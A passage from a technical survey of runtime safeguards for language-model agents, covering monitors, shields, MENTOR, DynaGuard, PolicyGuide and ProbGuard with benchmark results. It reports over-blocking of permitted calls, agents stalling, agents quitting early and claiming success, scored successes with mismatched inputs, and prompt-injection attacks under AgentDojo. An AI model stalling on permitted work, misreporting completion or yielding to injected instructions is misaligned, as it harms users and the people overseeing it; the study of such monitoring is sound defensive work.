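Blocking calls is not enough to enforce Ray's rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The rule is not a safety property, because a confirmation could still arrive after any number of empty steps. A monitor that must decide before the payment can't undo one it has allowed, and blocking one would also stop compliant runs.

Replacing the payment with another call doesn't help. A different action would spoil the compliant runs, and an equivalent payment would be just as irreversible.

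An *edit automaton* can enforce the rule. Ray credits this kind of monitor to Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, who described it in 2005. It can suppress an action, keep it, and insert it later:

| Agent proposes | Monitor holds afterwards | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The payment | Nothing |
| Wait | The payment | Nothing |
| Confirm | Nothing | Pay, then confirm |

If the confirmation never comes, the payment never runs, and a run without payments complies with the rule. Ray proves that edit automata can enforce every rule that a monitor can enforce by refusing calls, as well as some that such a monitor cannot, including this one.

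The proof treats the confirmation as one more action in the agent's stream, which arrives whether or not the payment has run. That is true of a confirmation message that the agent writes itself, but a bank sends a receipt only after it has received the payment. The monitor would therefore wait for the receipt while the bank waited for the payment. Holding back a call is also awkward for a language-model agent, which usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next. A payment tool that authorized the money first and collected it later would avoid the problem, because the authorization could lapse without loss.

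Blocking a call works when doing nothing complies with the rule. If the rule is "the order is eventually paid", blocking the payment forever violates it, so the safeguard would have to make the payment or get the agent to make it.

### Deadlock, livelock and stall

An agent can fail to finish in several ways. In a *deadlock*, the monitor permits no call that could change anything. In a *livelock*, calls can still run, but none can lead to completion. For example, if a faulty monitor blocked every payment, the assistant could keep reserving and cancelling indefinitely. Both terms describe what remains possible, while a *stall* describes the agent's behaviour. A stalled agent keeps proposing blocked or useless calls until its budget runs out, even if a permitted call would have finished the task.

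The supervisory control theory of Ramadge and Wonham includes a condition that excludes deadlock and livelock. Let $L_S$ be the set of event sequences that can occur under a supervisor $S$, and let $M_S$ be the set of those that end with the task complete. The supervisor is *nonblocking* if

$$L_S=\overline{M_S},$$

where the bar again means "all beginnings of". In words, whatever has happened so far, some continuation still completes the task. Despite its name, the condition doesn't limit how many events the supervisor refuses. A supervisor may refuse a great deal as long as a route to completion remains, but one that refuses everything fails the condition unless the task was complete from the start.

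The shielded purchasing assistant meets this condition. From the idle state, it can ask the manager for approval, receive it, reserve and pay. From U2, where it holds an unapproved reservation, it can cancel and then follow the same steps. Like test (2) for safety, the condition only requires that a good continuation exist. The assistant may never take it, or the manager may never approve.

### What completion requires of the environment

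A classical safety shield doesn't guarantee that the task gets done either. It always leaves the agent at least one permitted action, but in the idle state the agent is allowed to wait, and it may wait forever.

The table of the purchasing game shows from which states the assistant can force completion. The winning region $W$ for safety was the largest solution of an equation. Here the calculation needs the smallest solution of a similar one:

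$$R=\{\text{done}\}\cup\big(W\cap \mathrm{CPre}(R)\big).$$

The algorithm starts with the finished state and adds every safe state that has an action leading into the set whatever the environment does. The first pass adds A2 and A1, the two states with an approved reservation, because the assistant can pay there. The second pass adds the idle state with an approval, because the assistant can reserve and reach A2. The calculation then stops, because asking in the idle state without an approval may lead back to that same state, and the only safe action from U2 also leads to that idle state.

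Before the manager has said yes, no safeguard can guarantee the purchase, however far it looks ahead. The guarantee needs an assumption, such as that a manager who is asked repeatedly eventually agrees. The assistant can then complete the task from the idle state, provided it keeps asking. A probabilistic assumption can also work. If the manager approved each request with probability 0.9, independently of earlier answers, the chance of $n$ refusals in a row would be $0.1^n$. An assistant that kept asking would then succeed with probability one, although endless refusals would remain logically possible. Independence is a poor assumption about people, though, since a manager who refused because the budget is spent will probably refuse the same request tomorrow.

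The company could instead ask for something the assistant can always deliver, such as "pay for the item or report that the manager refused". Anand and colleagues write such an alternative as $F(q\vee r)$ in the specification language of MENTOR, a safeguard generated from company manuals. Here $F$ means "eventually", $q$ is the required action, and $r$ is the condition under which the manual waives it. If the manual has no such exception, the action is still required after a failed attempt.

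### Shields that push towards a goal

Some shields for reinforcement learning enforce liveness. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of MENTOR's developers, presents a shield placed after a trained agent that steers it towards goals as well as away from violations. The paper gives two reasons why earlier shields of this kind dealt mainly with safety. First, a safety shield interferes as little as possible by using a most permissive strategy, and liveness properties don't readily yield one. Second, whether an agent satisfies a liveness property can be determined only from the infinite run, but a shield has to act on a finite one.

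The solution uses a *strategy template*, which represents infinitely many winning strategies. It turns the distant goal into local requirements on the choices in each state. For the purchasing assistant, a template could mark paying as unsafe in the idle state and asking as the action that makes progress. The assistant could still wait for a while, but it could not keep returning to the idle state forever without asking. This requirement concerns choices the assistant has already made, so a shield can track it from the history.

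The shield then rules out unsafe actions and makes the agent more likely to choose actions that make progress, by an amount that depends on an enforcement parameter $\gamma$. Suppose that without the shield, the assistant has a 5% chance of asking at each idle step, so it takes 20 steps on average to ask. If the shield raises the chance to 25%, the average falls to 4 steps. A low $\gamma$ keeps the agent close to its own preferences, and a user can raise $\gamma$ when the goal becomes urgent, for instance when a robot's battery is almost empty. In the demonstration, a simulated robot collects rewards on a grid and has to keep returning to certain cells. The user can adjust $\gamma$, build walls and add target cells while the robot is moving.

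This method needs access to the agent's action probabilities, which providers of commercial language models mostly don't reveal. It also needs a model of which states can follow which, though not of how likely each transition is. If this transition model includes an outcome that can't happen, a safety shield will be more careful than necessary, but a liveness shield may rely on that outcome to reach its goal. For example, it may count on a manager's approval that never comes. Anand, Nayak and colleagues therefore say that an approximate model should include too many possible transitions for safety and too few for liveness. They leave the construction of such models to future work.

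### Agents that stalled after a block

When Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR against other safeguards, the others failed most often by stalling. In one task, a user asks for a business-class seat on a 90-minute flight. The manual forbids business class on flights under six hours unless there is an urgent business need, and the user has mentioned none, so the agent should book economy. The rule language AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but it didn't tell the agent what to do instead, and 5 runs ended with no flight booked. A permitted economy booking would have completed the task, so this was neither a deadlock nor a livelock.

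In the second case, an agent based on Gemma 4 had to book an economy flight and began by trying to look up the existing reservation and search for flights. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge, blocked all 50 calls the agent made. Its stated reason was that the agent first had to list the details and get the user's explicit confirmation. The manual requires this only before actions that update the booking database, and these calls only read data. The agent kept cycling through the same three lookups, even after the test program told it to finish. DynaGuard's judge receives the calls that have run but not the ones it has blocked, so its input did not show that the agent was repeating itself.

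These two stalls have different causes. AgentSpec's block was correct but gave no direction, so better guidance might have helped. DynaGuard's judge misread the manual, and no guidance could have helped while it kept blocking permitted calls.

MENTOR's developers chose both examples to illustrate its advantages over AgentSpec. Their translation procedure also generated the rules that AgentSpec enforced, although in a separate comparison these rules did about as well as those from AgentSpec's own generator. AgentSpec can also respond to a forbidden call by running a predefined action, so a rule could have made it book economy. The examples show that stalls happen, but not how often they would happen with carefully written rules.

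### Blocking changes what the agent does next

The argument that refusals are harmless treats a blocked call as if the agent had never proposed it. A language-model agent, however, continues from a conversation in which its call has failed, and may propose something it would not otherwise have proposed. Ray tested this by running a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo. A second language model scored each proposed call for risk, and the monitor dropped calls that scored above a threshold. There were 949 episodes in each condition:

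| Monitor | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Stricter | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter monitor stopped nearly all the attacks by stopping most of the agent's work. The harm is clearest in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a monitor. There the stricter monitor blocked 85% of calls, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter monitor interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks across all tasks may be due to chance.

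Ray then repeated the experiment on the 389 episodes from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had sometimes worked, and compared each episode with and without the stricter monitor. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the monitor, and five succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that the blocks sent the agent down other paths, where it fell for attacks it would otherwise have avoided. This explanation is plausible, but five cases are weak evidence for it. Without any monitor, the same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the repeat, although Ray had set the models to minimize randomness, so some episodes change their outcome even when nothing else changes. With the lighter monitor, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Those 22 could come from rerouting, this instability, or both.

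The theoretical version of the argument doesn't depend on these counts. Ray describes two systems that run for two steps. In both, the first proposal is a violation with probability $q$, and if the monitor allows it, the second proposal is harmless. The monitor's judge gives every proposal the same score. The systems differ only after a block. System A then proposes something harmless, while system B proposes another violation with probability $p$. A monitor that must never let a violation through has to block the first proposal in both systems. In A it can allow the second, but in B it must block again. The expected number of harmless calls that it blocks is

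$$\text{A: } 1-q,\qquad \text{B: } (1-q)+(1-p).$$

With $q=p=0.5$, the cost is 0.5 in A and 1 in B. But A and B behave identically until a monitor blocks a call, so a developer who has only logs of unmonitored runs can't tell which system they have. To measure the cost, they have to run the agent with the monitor.

A monitor also performs better if it keeps a record of its own blocks. Ray calculates this for another two-step model, in which the second proposal always gets the same risk score but is far more likely to be a violation if the first, blocked proposal had a high score. When the monitor may let a violation through in at most 5% of episodes, it blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode if it uses the first score as well. It blocks 0.86 if it uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 if it uses one fixed threshold. Although the model is invented, the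 result suggests that DynaGuard's judge would have benefited from a record of the calls it had blocked.

### When agents recover

Other studies found that agents cope well with refusals. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, four simple checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on simulated airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The tools in this test carry out forbidden calls without returning an error, and such calls caused 78% of the failures in unchecked runs. Blocking a forbidden cancellation, for example, prevents a permanent error in the database and gives the agent a chance to take the correct action.

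Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a check blocked at least one call. Success there rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, it rose by 5 percentage points, which could be chance. Two thirds of the runs with checks in the first group still failed. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

The accuracy of the checks mattered a great deal. The check on cancellations produced most of the gain, and an audit found all 161 of its blocks correct. A check on baggage changes was right in only 2 of 42 cases. When the researchers tried similar checks on retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden calls, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, though this may be due to chance. A coding error made one of the checks block corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

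The highest recovery rate comes from a simulation of medical evacuations in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026). A scripted planner had to deliver a casualty's record to a medical facility without knowing the rules on who may receive it. Without the safeguard, it delivered the record in all 400 episodes but broke a rule in 77% of them. With the safeguard, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85%. The safeguard blocked the planner in 308 episodes, and the planner still found a compliant way to deliver in 248 of them (80.5%), with a median of two extra tool calls. It correctly gave up in the other 60, where no compliant facility was within reach.

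This planner was written to respond to refusals. If the safeguard rejected the destination, the planner tried the next facility, and if an authorization was missing, it requested one. The 80.5% therefore shows how often a competent planner could find a way forward after a refusal, not how often a language model would. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, broke no rule in 24 episodes under the safeguard but met an average of 4.6 refusals per episode when nobody was attacking it. The safeguard can't express a requirement such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility", so progress depended entirely on the planner.

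With LeanGuard, agents later got at most 9.1% of denied actions allowed. That looks much less encouraging, but Sankar and colleagues counted individual actions, some of which should never have run, such as a refund the customer wasn't entitled to.

The studies suggest that an agent recovers when the block is correct, a compliant alternative exists, and the agent can work out what that alternative is. The evacuation planner met all three conditions except when no facility was available. DynaGuard's judge was wrong to block the agent. The agent under AgentSpec could not work out the alternative. It is still unclear how much an explanation helps. *Reason Less, Verify More* notes that its checks return a structured reason with each refusal, and that part of the gain may come from this message instead of the block.

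### Retry limits, reminders and refusing to let the agent finish

Developers of reactive monitors have added several measures against stalls. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes a monitor that returns a short explanation with each block and gives the agent a fixed number of retries. The safeguard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) does the same, but once the retries run out it blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the complete history. A retry limit turns an endless stall into a visible failure after a known number of steps. It can't complete the task, although the person alerted may be able to.

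Other systems remind the agent what is left to do. *Soteria* (2026) combines a blocking monitor with a worklist, a flowchart of the remaining steps that shrinks as results arrive. The worklist helps the agent make progress but doesn't guarantee it, because the agent can still depart from the plan.

If ending the run is itself a call, a monitor can also keep the agent from finishing too early by blocking that call. This enforces a safety property such as "never finish with the order unpaid". MENTOR does this while a required action is outstanding. The agent can no longer stop halfway and report success, but it also can't stop at all if the manager keeps saying no. Anand and colleagues therefore set a limit, which was 25 tool calls in one of their benchmarks. After that, MENTOR lets the agent finish even if the required action is still missing.

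## Looking ahead by solving a game on the written rules

MENTOR derives both its blocks and its directions from a game that it builds before the agent starts. It builds this game from only a company's manual and a list of the available tools, so it shows how much lookahead written rules can provide without a separate environment model.

### From a manual to formulas

Anand and colleagues use three language-model agents to turn the manual into formal rules. A translator writes the rules, and an evaluator writes example traces and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program then compares the labels with the results of applying the formal rules to the traces. Where they disagree, the translator revises a rule or contests a label, and an orchestrator settles remaining disputes. This repeats until the rules and labels agree or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

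For a single route, MENTOR writes the travel manual's rules on distance checks and short flights, together with the duty to make the requested booking, in temporal logic as

$$\neg(\text{train}\vee\text{flight})\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{checked},$$

$$G(\text{short}\rightarrow G\,\neg\text{flight}),$$

$$F(\text{train\_ok}\vee\text{flight\_ok}).$$

The operator $\mathbf{W}$ means "weak until", so the agent may not book until it has checked the distance, and if it never checks, it must never book. The second formula rules out flights for the rest of the run if the distance is under 500 km. The third is an obligation that remains unmet until a booking succeeds. Without it, an agent could check the distance, stop, and still comply. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

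The manual sets limits on business class, such as requiring an urgent reason. These limits concern an argument of the call, so MENTOR writes them as a constraint for an SMT solver. The solver can check the proposed class and search for one that the rules permit.

### One booking, step by step

MENTOR translates the temporal formulas into a finite game in which the agent chooses a tool and the environment chooses the outcome. Each state records what the rest of the run must still satisfy. Violating a requirement leads to a losing state that the game never leaves. The run ends with a special call, "done", which leads to the winning state only if no requirement is still unmet.

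A *strategy template* then marks the calls in each state. An *unsafe* call violates a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and a *progressing* call helps fulfil an open duty. The three formulas give these marks:

| Situation | Unsafe calls | Progressing calls |
|---|---|---|
| Distance not checked | Book train, book flight, done | Check distance |
| Under 500 km | Book flight, done | Book train |
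| 500 km or more | Done | Book train, book flight |
| 500 km or more, booking confirmed | None | Done |

Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

1. A *labeller*, which is another language model, turns the request into a structured record with the route, the class and the entry "urgent: false". The record opens the booking duty.
2. The agent tries to book a train and then a flight. MENTOR blocks both calls, cites the rule and suggests checking the distance.
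3. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km. The labeller reads the tool's reply and assigns it the label "500 km or more".
4. The agent proposes a business-class flight. The template marks flight bookings as progressing, but the argument constraint fails, so MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy.
5. The agent books economy and the tool confirms. No duty is open any more, so the agent may finish.

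### How the template guides the agent

The method behind the template comes from Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*. For a safety game with winning region $W_0$, where $V^0$ is the set of states in which the agent moves and $E$ the set of possible moves, the unsafe moves are

$$S=\{(u,v)\in E \mid u\in V^0\cap W_0,\; v\notin W_0\}.$$

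These are exactly the moves that would take the agent out of the winning region. Forbidding only these moves gives the agent the same freedom as the most permissive strategy of a classical shield.

Progress needs a different condition. A *live group* $H$ is a set of moves that lead towards a goal, and the template requires

$$GF\,\mathrm{src}(H)\;\rightarrow\;GF\,H.$$

In words, if the agent keeps returning forever to the states where these moves start, it must also keep taking one of the moves. Computing a template has the same worst-case complexity as solving the game in the usual way. Templates for separate requirements can often be combined, so a company could add a rule without solving everything again. Combining them can fail in principle, but it found the full winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games the researchers tried.

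An agent's run is finite, so it can never violate a condition about what happens infinitely often. MENTOR therefore uses the progress marks as guidance. Its *prompt shield* adds text to the tool's output, with a reminder of the open duties and a call that would help fulfil them. Its *token shield* changes the probabilities from which the language model draws the next piece of text, called a token. Before rescaling, the new probability of a token $\tau$ is

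$$\tilde p(\tau)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the token can lead only to unsafe calls,}\\ p(\tau)+\eta\, b_\tau & \text{if it continues a progressing call,}\\ p(\tau) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The counter $b_\tau$ starts at 1 and rises with each step in which the agent doesn't make the progressing call. Anand and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.5. If a progressing token starts with a probability of 0.1 and MENTOR changes no other token, its probability rises to 0.40 at first, then to 0.55 and 0.64 if the agent keeps choosing other calls.

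In one test, an agent had to treat a patient with low magnesium, and the rules required it to check the inventory before giving any food. Under the prompt shield, the small model Llama 3.1 did not follow the suggestion, repeated the blocked call and never treated the patient. The token shield prevented the model from generating the forbidden call. The model then checked the inventory, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

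The token shield needs access to the model's probabilities and has to fit each model's tool-call format. MENTOR also checks the finished call, because the token shield restricts each argument separately, and two values that are each permitted on their own may be forbidden together.

### What the game assumes about the answers

How far MENTOR looks ahead depends on what "unavoidable" means. Anand and colleagues describe MENTOR in a way that fits both test (2) and test (3), and they don't specify in their appendices how the game is solved or which outcomes the environment may choose. MENTOR most likely applies test (3). The strongest evidence is the template method they cite, in which a state is winning only if the agent can win whatever its opponent does.

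MENTOR can't apply that test to the duties without a further assumption. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) describes the standard game for finite runs, in which the agent must satisfy the formula under every admissible behaviour of the environment and then chooses when to stop. If the airline and the railway may reject every booking, no strategy guarantees a successful one, so the agent starts in a losing position and the template has no winning region to protect. MENTOR must therefore treat duties separately from prohibitions or assume that bookings eventually succeed.

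In *Follow the STARs*, Anand and colleagues offer one possible assumption. They distinguish winning surely, which means winning in every possible run, from winning *almost surely*, which means winning with probability one, as in the example of repeated requests to the manager. MENTOR adapts their template technique, but its description does not specify which kind of winning it uses.

For the purchasing assistant, these choices decide whether the lookahead helps at all. Rule 2 is easy to write in MENTOR's language if waiting counts as a tool call:

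$$G\big(\text{reserved}\rightarrow X(\text{settled}\vee X\,\text{settled})\big),$$

where "settled" means a payment or an accepted cancellation. The table shows what happens if the assistant has reserved without approval and proposes to ask the manager. It covers only Rules 1 and 2, without a duty to buy.

| Outcomes in the game | One good trace is enough | The agent needs a winning strategy |
|---|---|---|
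| Every cancellation succeeds | Permits asking | Permits asking |
| Any call may fail | Permits asking | Would already have refused the reservation |
| A cancellation succeeds only in the first step | Permits asking | Refuses asking |

Only the last cell matches the classical shield's verdict, and it requires the fact about the supplier's terms. MENTOR's language has categories for safety requirements and obligations but none for assumptions about the environment. The company could get round this by turning the fact into a rule for the agent: "request a cancellation only in the first step after reserving". If permitted cancellations then succeed in the game, solving the game can show that a manager's refusal would leave the agent no way to comply. But someone at the company still has to know the supplier's terms and put them in the manual.

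Solving the game can reveal conflicts between the written rules themselves without any such fact. If the company added its third rule, which requires a wait after asking, MENTOR would refuse the question whichever test it applies.

Under Rule 2, a correct verdict may still come too late. When the assistant proposes to ask, the prompt shield blocks the call and suggests cancelling, but the proposal has already used the only step in which the supplier accepts a cancellation. MENTOR advances through its game only when a call runs, so its count would still show two steps left. The token shield would keep the assistant from proposing the question, but it can't force the assistant to call any tool.

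The lookahead also covers only the choice of tool, because the game does not include the tools' arguments. Suppose a manual requires the agent to book a hotel and a flight for at most 500 euros in total. The agent proposes a hotel for 450 euros when the cheapest flight costs 100. MENTOR can check the flight's price against the remaining budget once the agent proposes the flight, but by then the hotel booking has left only 50 euros. The template gave no warning before the hotel was booked because it tracks only whether the agent has booked a hotel.

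### What the scores show

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on MANTRA, a benchmark that the same four researchers had built, and on AgentOrca, which comes from another group. Each task ran five times. Their main measure, Pass^5, is the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded:

$$\text{Pass}^5=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{\alpha_i}{5}\Big/\binom55,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the number of successful runs on task $i$. A task with four successes therefore counts as zero. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs, independently each time, would score only 33%.

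| Domain | Agent | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentOrca Bank | Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| AgentOrca Bank | Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| AgentOrca Healthcare | Gemma 4 | 15% | 82% | 74% |
| MANTRA Operations | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 77% | not tested |
| MANTRA τ²-airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 61% | not tested |
| MANTRA τ²-retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 26% | not tested |

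The gains were largest for agents that often failed without help. For Haiku 4.5 on the retail tasks, the difference was smaller than the standard error. But its single-run success rate rose from 29% to 41%, so the shield probably helped in some runs without making the agent reliable. GPT-5.4 mini had the opposite pattern in Sneaky Sasquatch, the MANTRA domain with the magnesium patient. The share of tasks it solved every time rose from 49% to 63%, while the share it solved at least once fell from 95% to 86%.

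MENTOR usually beat DynaGuard, Progent and AgentSpec, but in one comparison on Operations, Qwen3.6 scored 77% with AgentSpec and 70% with MENTOR. The unshielded scores are also unstable. Qwen3 scored 45% on the 47 Operations tasks in the main comparison and 28% on them in another. This gap is unexplained in the paper and is larger than GPT-5.4 mini's gain from MENTOR on the same tasks.

None of these results isolates the value of lookahead. The researchers varied the models that translate, label and act, but didn't test a version of MENTOR that blocks only immediate violations and keeps the advice. In the published part of the game, every unsafe call breaks a requirement at once, so a monitor with a complete record would refuse the same calls. The most informative comparison is with AgentSpec rules from MENTOR's own translation loop. On 40 airline tasks, Qwen3 scored 30% without a shield,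 35% with those rules and 55% with MENTOR. This suggests that giving guidance and tracking duties matter, though the two systems' rule languages also differ.

A third benchmark, SOP-Bench, shows why the argument checks matter. In its patient-intake tasks, agents look up details such as a patient's insurance status and pass them to a registration tool. The benchmark's version of that tool returns the stored correct answer whatever the inputs, and the scorer doesn't check the inputs either. Of the unshielded Qwen3 runs scored as successful, 68% had registered a patient with inputs that didn't match the lookups. With the prompt shield, none of the successful runs had.

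### Errors in translation and labelling

Even a perfect solution to the game will enforce the wrong rules if the manual was translated incorrectly. Language models wrote both the translated rules and the example traces, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the rules capture the manual. The quality of the translator makes a large difference. Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of the Operations tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, compared with 34% with rules written by a Claude Sonnet model.

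A shield with wrong labels can be worse than no shield. In Sneaky Sasquatch, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but on only 2% to 7% when open-weight models without extra training did. Without a shield, Qwen3 solved 33% of these tasks in all five runs, a stricter standard. A small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels brought the three-run figure back up to 68%. GPT-4.1 cost about 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per task, so cost is a weak reason to choose a poor labeller.

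MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it can't correct a false statement to a customer, and its developers consider it unsuitable for tasks that require conversation with people. The 25-call limit on enforcing open duties applies on MANTRA, where the agent may make up to 40 calls. On AgentOrca both limits are 200, so the duties never lapse before the run ends.

### SafeTap puts the data into the game

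MENTOR keeps arguments out of its game because they can take unlimited values. In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez include such data by restricting it to fixed ranges. Their system controls a simulated four-legged robot. A language model translates a command such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a *bitvector*, a fixed-length string of zeros and ones that encodes the gait, speed, direction and posture. A second bitvector describes the surroundings, including the terrain, the slope, the distance to obstacles and the battery level.

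Rules can then compare numbers directly:

$$G(\text{terrain}=\text{slippery}\rightarrow\text{speed}\le 3).$$

Unlike MENTOR, SafeTap has explicit formulas for the environment. One of them limits changes in slope to two levels per step. The supplier's cancellation terms would belong in a formula like this. Within such limits, the environment can take any sequence of values, so the shield must also handle a sudden change from flat to slippery ground.

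The action has 17 bits and the description of the surroundings 20, which allows $2^{37}$ combinations per step, about 137 billion. Listing them all would be impractical. SafeTap relies on *synthesis modulo theories*, which separates reasoning about time from reasoning about data:

1. It reduces the specification to one with only yes-or-no variables, such as whether the speed is at most 3. The new specification is realizable exactly when the original is.
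2. A standard tool solves the game on the simpler specification.
3. If the robot's proposed action is unsafe, a *Skolem function* computes concrete values for a safe one.

For a requirement of the form $\forall x\,\exists y\,R(x,y)$, a Skolem function $h$ takes the current input $x$ and returns a response $h(x)$ such that $R(x,h(x))$ always holds. For example, if the rules require the output $y=x+1$ whenever the input $x$ signals a hazard, then $h(x)=x+1$ works. Because the shield sends its correction straight to the robot, safety doesn't depend on whether the language model follows advice. Such a shield could send the purchasing assistant's cancellation itself.

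Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 scenarios of 1,000 steps each. Without the shield, commands in human language led to 495 safety violations, and a language model that planned on its own caused 560. With the shield, there were none in either setting. When the planner received explanations of the corrections, it still caused 356 violations in unshielded runs, so explanations helped but didn't make the shield unnecessary. The shield also slowed the robot, whose average speed fell from 11.0 to 7.1 on a scale from 0 to 15 in tests with odd or vague commands.

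The theory predicts these zeros when the simulation stays within the model. The simulated slope, for instance, changes by at most two levels per step, as the formula assumes. The researchers haven't yet tested the shield on a physical robot, where sensors are noisy and the ground may not fit the categories. The reported timings also need checking. The shield's 0.1 milliseconds is credible, but about 3.6 milliseconds is implausibly fast for a large hosted model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate a command.

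In the worst case, the computation grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rules, with a further exponential increase from the width of the bitvectors. Rodríguez and Sánchez synthesize only a shield, not a complete controller, because a finite model of the robot's whole physical world would be either too crude or too large. Business data poses a similar problem, since a payment amount fits easily into a bitvector but a manager's free-text reply needs a labeller, as in MENTOR.

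### PolicyGuide follows a workflow without solving a game

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) also gives the agent directions, but doesn't compute them from a game. Before deployment, a language model turns a company's manual into a *workflow graph*, a flowchart of the compliant ways to handle each request. To collect an overdue phone bill, for example, the agent must confirm that the bill is overdue, check the amount, send a payment request, wait for the customer to accept, take the payment, and verify that the bill is paid.

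Before each reply to the customer, another language model, the verifier, starts at the agent's last recorded position in the graph and checks each step until it finds one the agent hasn't completed. The agent then receives an instruction for that step. Ordinary code stores the position, so the verifier doesn't have to reconstruct it from a long conversation.

Kang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. They ran each task four times and counted the tasks that succeeded every time:

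| Domain | No guidance | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The large telecom gain fits the fact that more of the telecom rules depend on the order of steps. Kang and colleagues classified 27 of the 50 telecom requirements this way, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 for retail. PolicyGuard, an earlier system from the same group, also checks only calls that change data. Many telecom repairs take place on the customer's own phone, so the agent may make no such call.

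Tracking the agent's position matters as much as having the graph. On 40 telecom tasks, PolicyGuide scored 67.5%. An agent given the graph but no verifier scored 32.5%, and one with a verifier that had only the original manual scored 35.0%. The extra work made tasks take more than five times as long and cost about $0.34 to $0.56 per task.

PolicyGuide mostly advises. It stops the first unauthorized data-changing call after each customer message, but then turns this check off until the next message, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call can get it through. Turning the check off prevents endless stalls, but it also removes any firm guarantee.

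Kang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealized version whose verifier never errs and can bind the agent. Such a verifier keeps the trace valid exactly when it acts before every step at which the agent could first depart from the workflow. A trace is valid if some compliant completion still exists, as in test (2). The proof also assumes that replies from users and tools never make a valid trace invalid. The manager's "no" makes the trace invalid when the purchasing assistant holds an unapproved reservation and has one step left, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. A workflow graph that put approval before reservation would avoid the dead end, but the model or person writing the graph would have to supply that order, because PolicyGuide doesn't compute it.

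## Looking ahead with learned predictions

A game or a workflow graph contains only what somebody has written down. The purchasing company may never have written down how often its manager refuses a request, but it can work out the rate from its logs of earlier runs. Some safeguards therefore learn what is likely to happen next, either from past runs or from a language model's general knowledge, and intervene when they predict a bad outcome.

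### A Markov chain learned from past runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, present a monitor from the group that built AgentSpec, first released under the name Pro2Guard. It learns a *Markov chain*, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state from each current state. The method has five steps:

1. An expert defines what counts as unsafe. For a household robot, the rule might be that it must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.
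2. ProbGuard reduces every situation to yes-or-no facts taken from the rule: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is one state.
3. The agent runs repeatedly before deployment, and ProbGuard counts how often each state follows each other state. In the published example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 transitions from the state "stove off, in the kitchen", which gives a probability of 16.85%.
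4. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates, for each state, the probability $P_{\text{safe}}$ of never reaching an unsafe state.
5. During a run, ProbGuard determines the current state and intervenes if $P_{\text{safe}}$ is below a threshold $\theta$.

It can intervene by stopping the agent, alerting a person, or adding a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning, which the agent may ignore, contains the rule, the current state and the transition that makes the state risky.

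Rules with deadlines need one addition to the state, a counter that runs down until the agent has done what the rule requires. The purchasing company's Rule 2 would fit this form.

Some transitions are possible but never occur in the recorded runs. ProbGuard therefore adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible:

$$\hat P(s_j\mid s_i)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}.$$

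Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded transitions from state $s_i$ to $s_j$, $n_i$ is the total number from $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of possible next states. Suppose a state has two possible next states, one safe and one unsafe, and the agent has moved to the safe one all three times it left. The estimated probability of moving to the unsafe one is $(0+1)/(3+2)=0.2$. With little data, ProbGuard can therefore raise an alarm about a transition that is absent from its data.

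### What the statistical guarantee covers

If $p$ is the true probability of staying safe and $\hat p$ is the learned estimate, ProbGuard's guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Its developers use $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, so the estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. This margin is coarse for a safety monitor because an estimated risk of 8% would satisfy the guarantee whether the true risk was zero or 18%.

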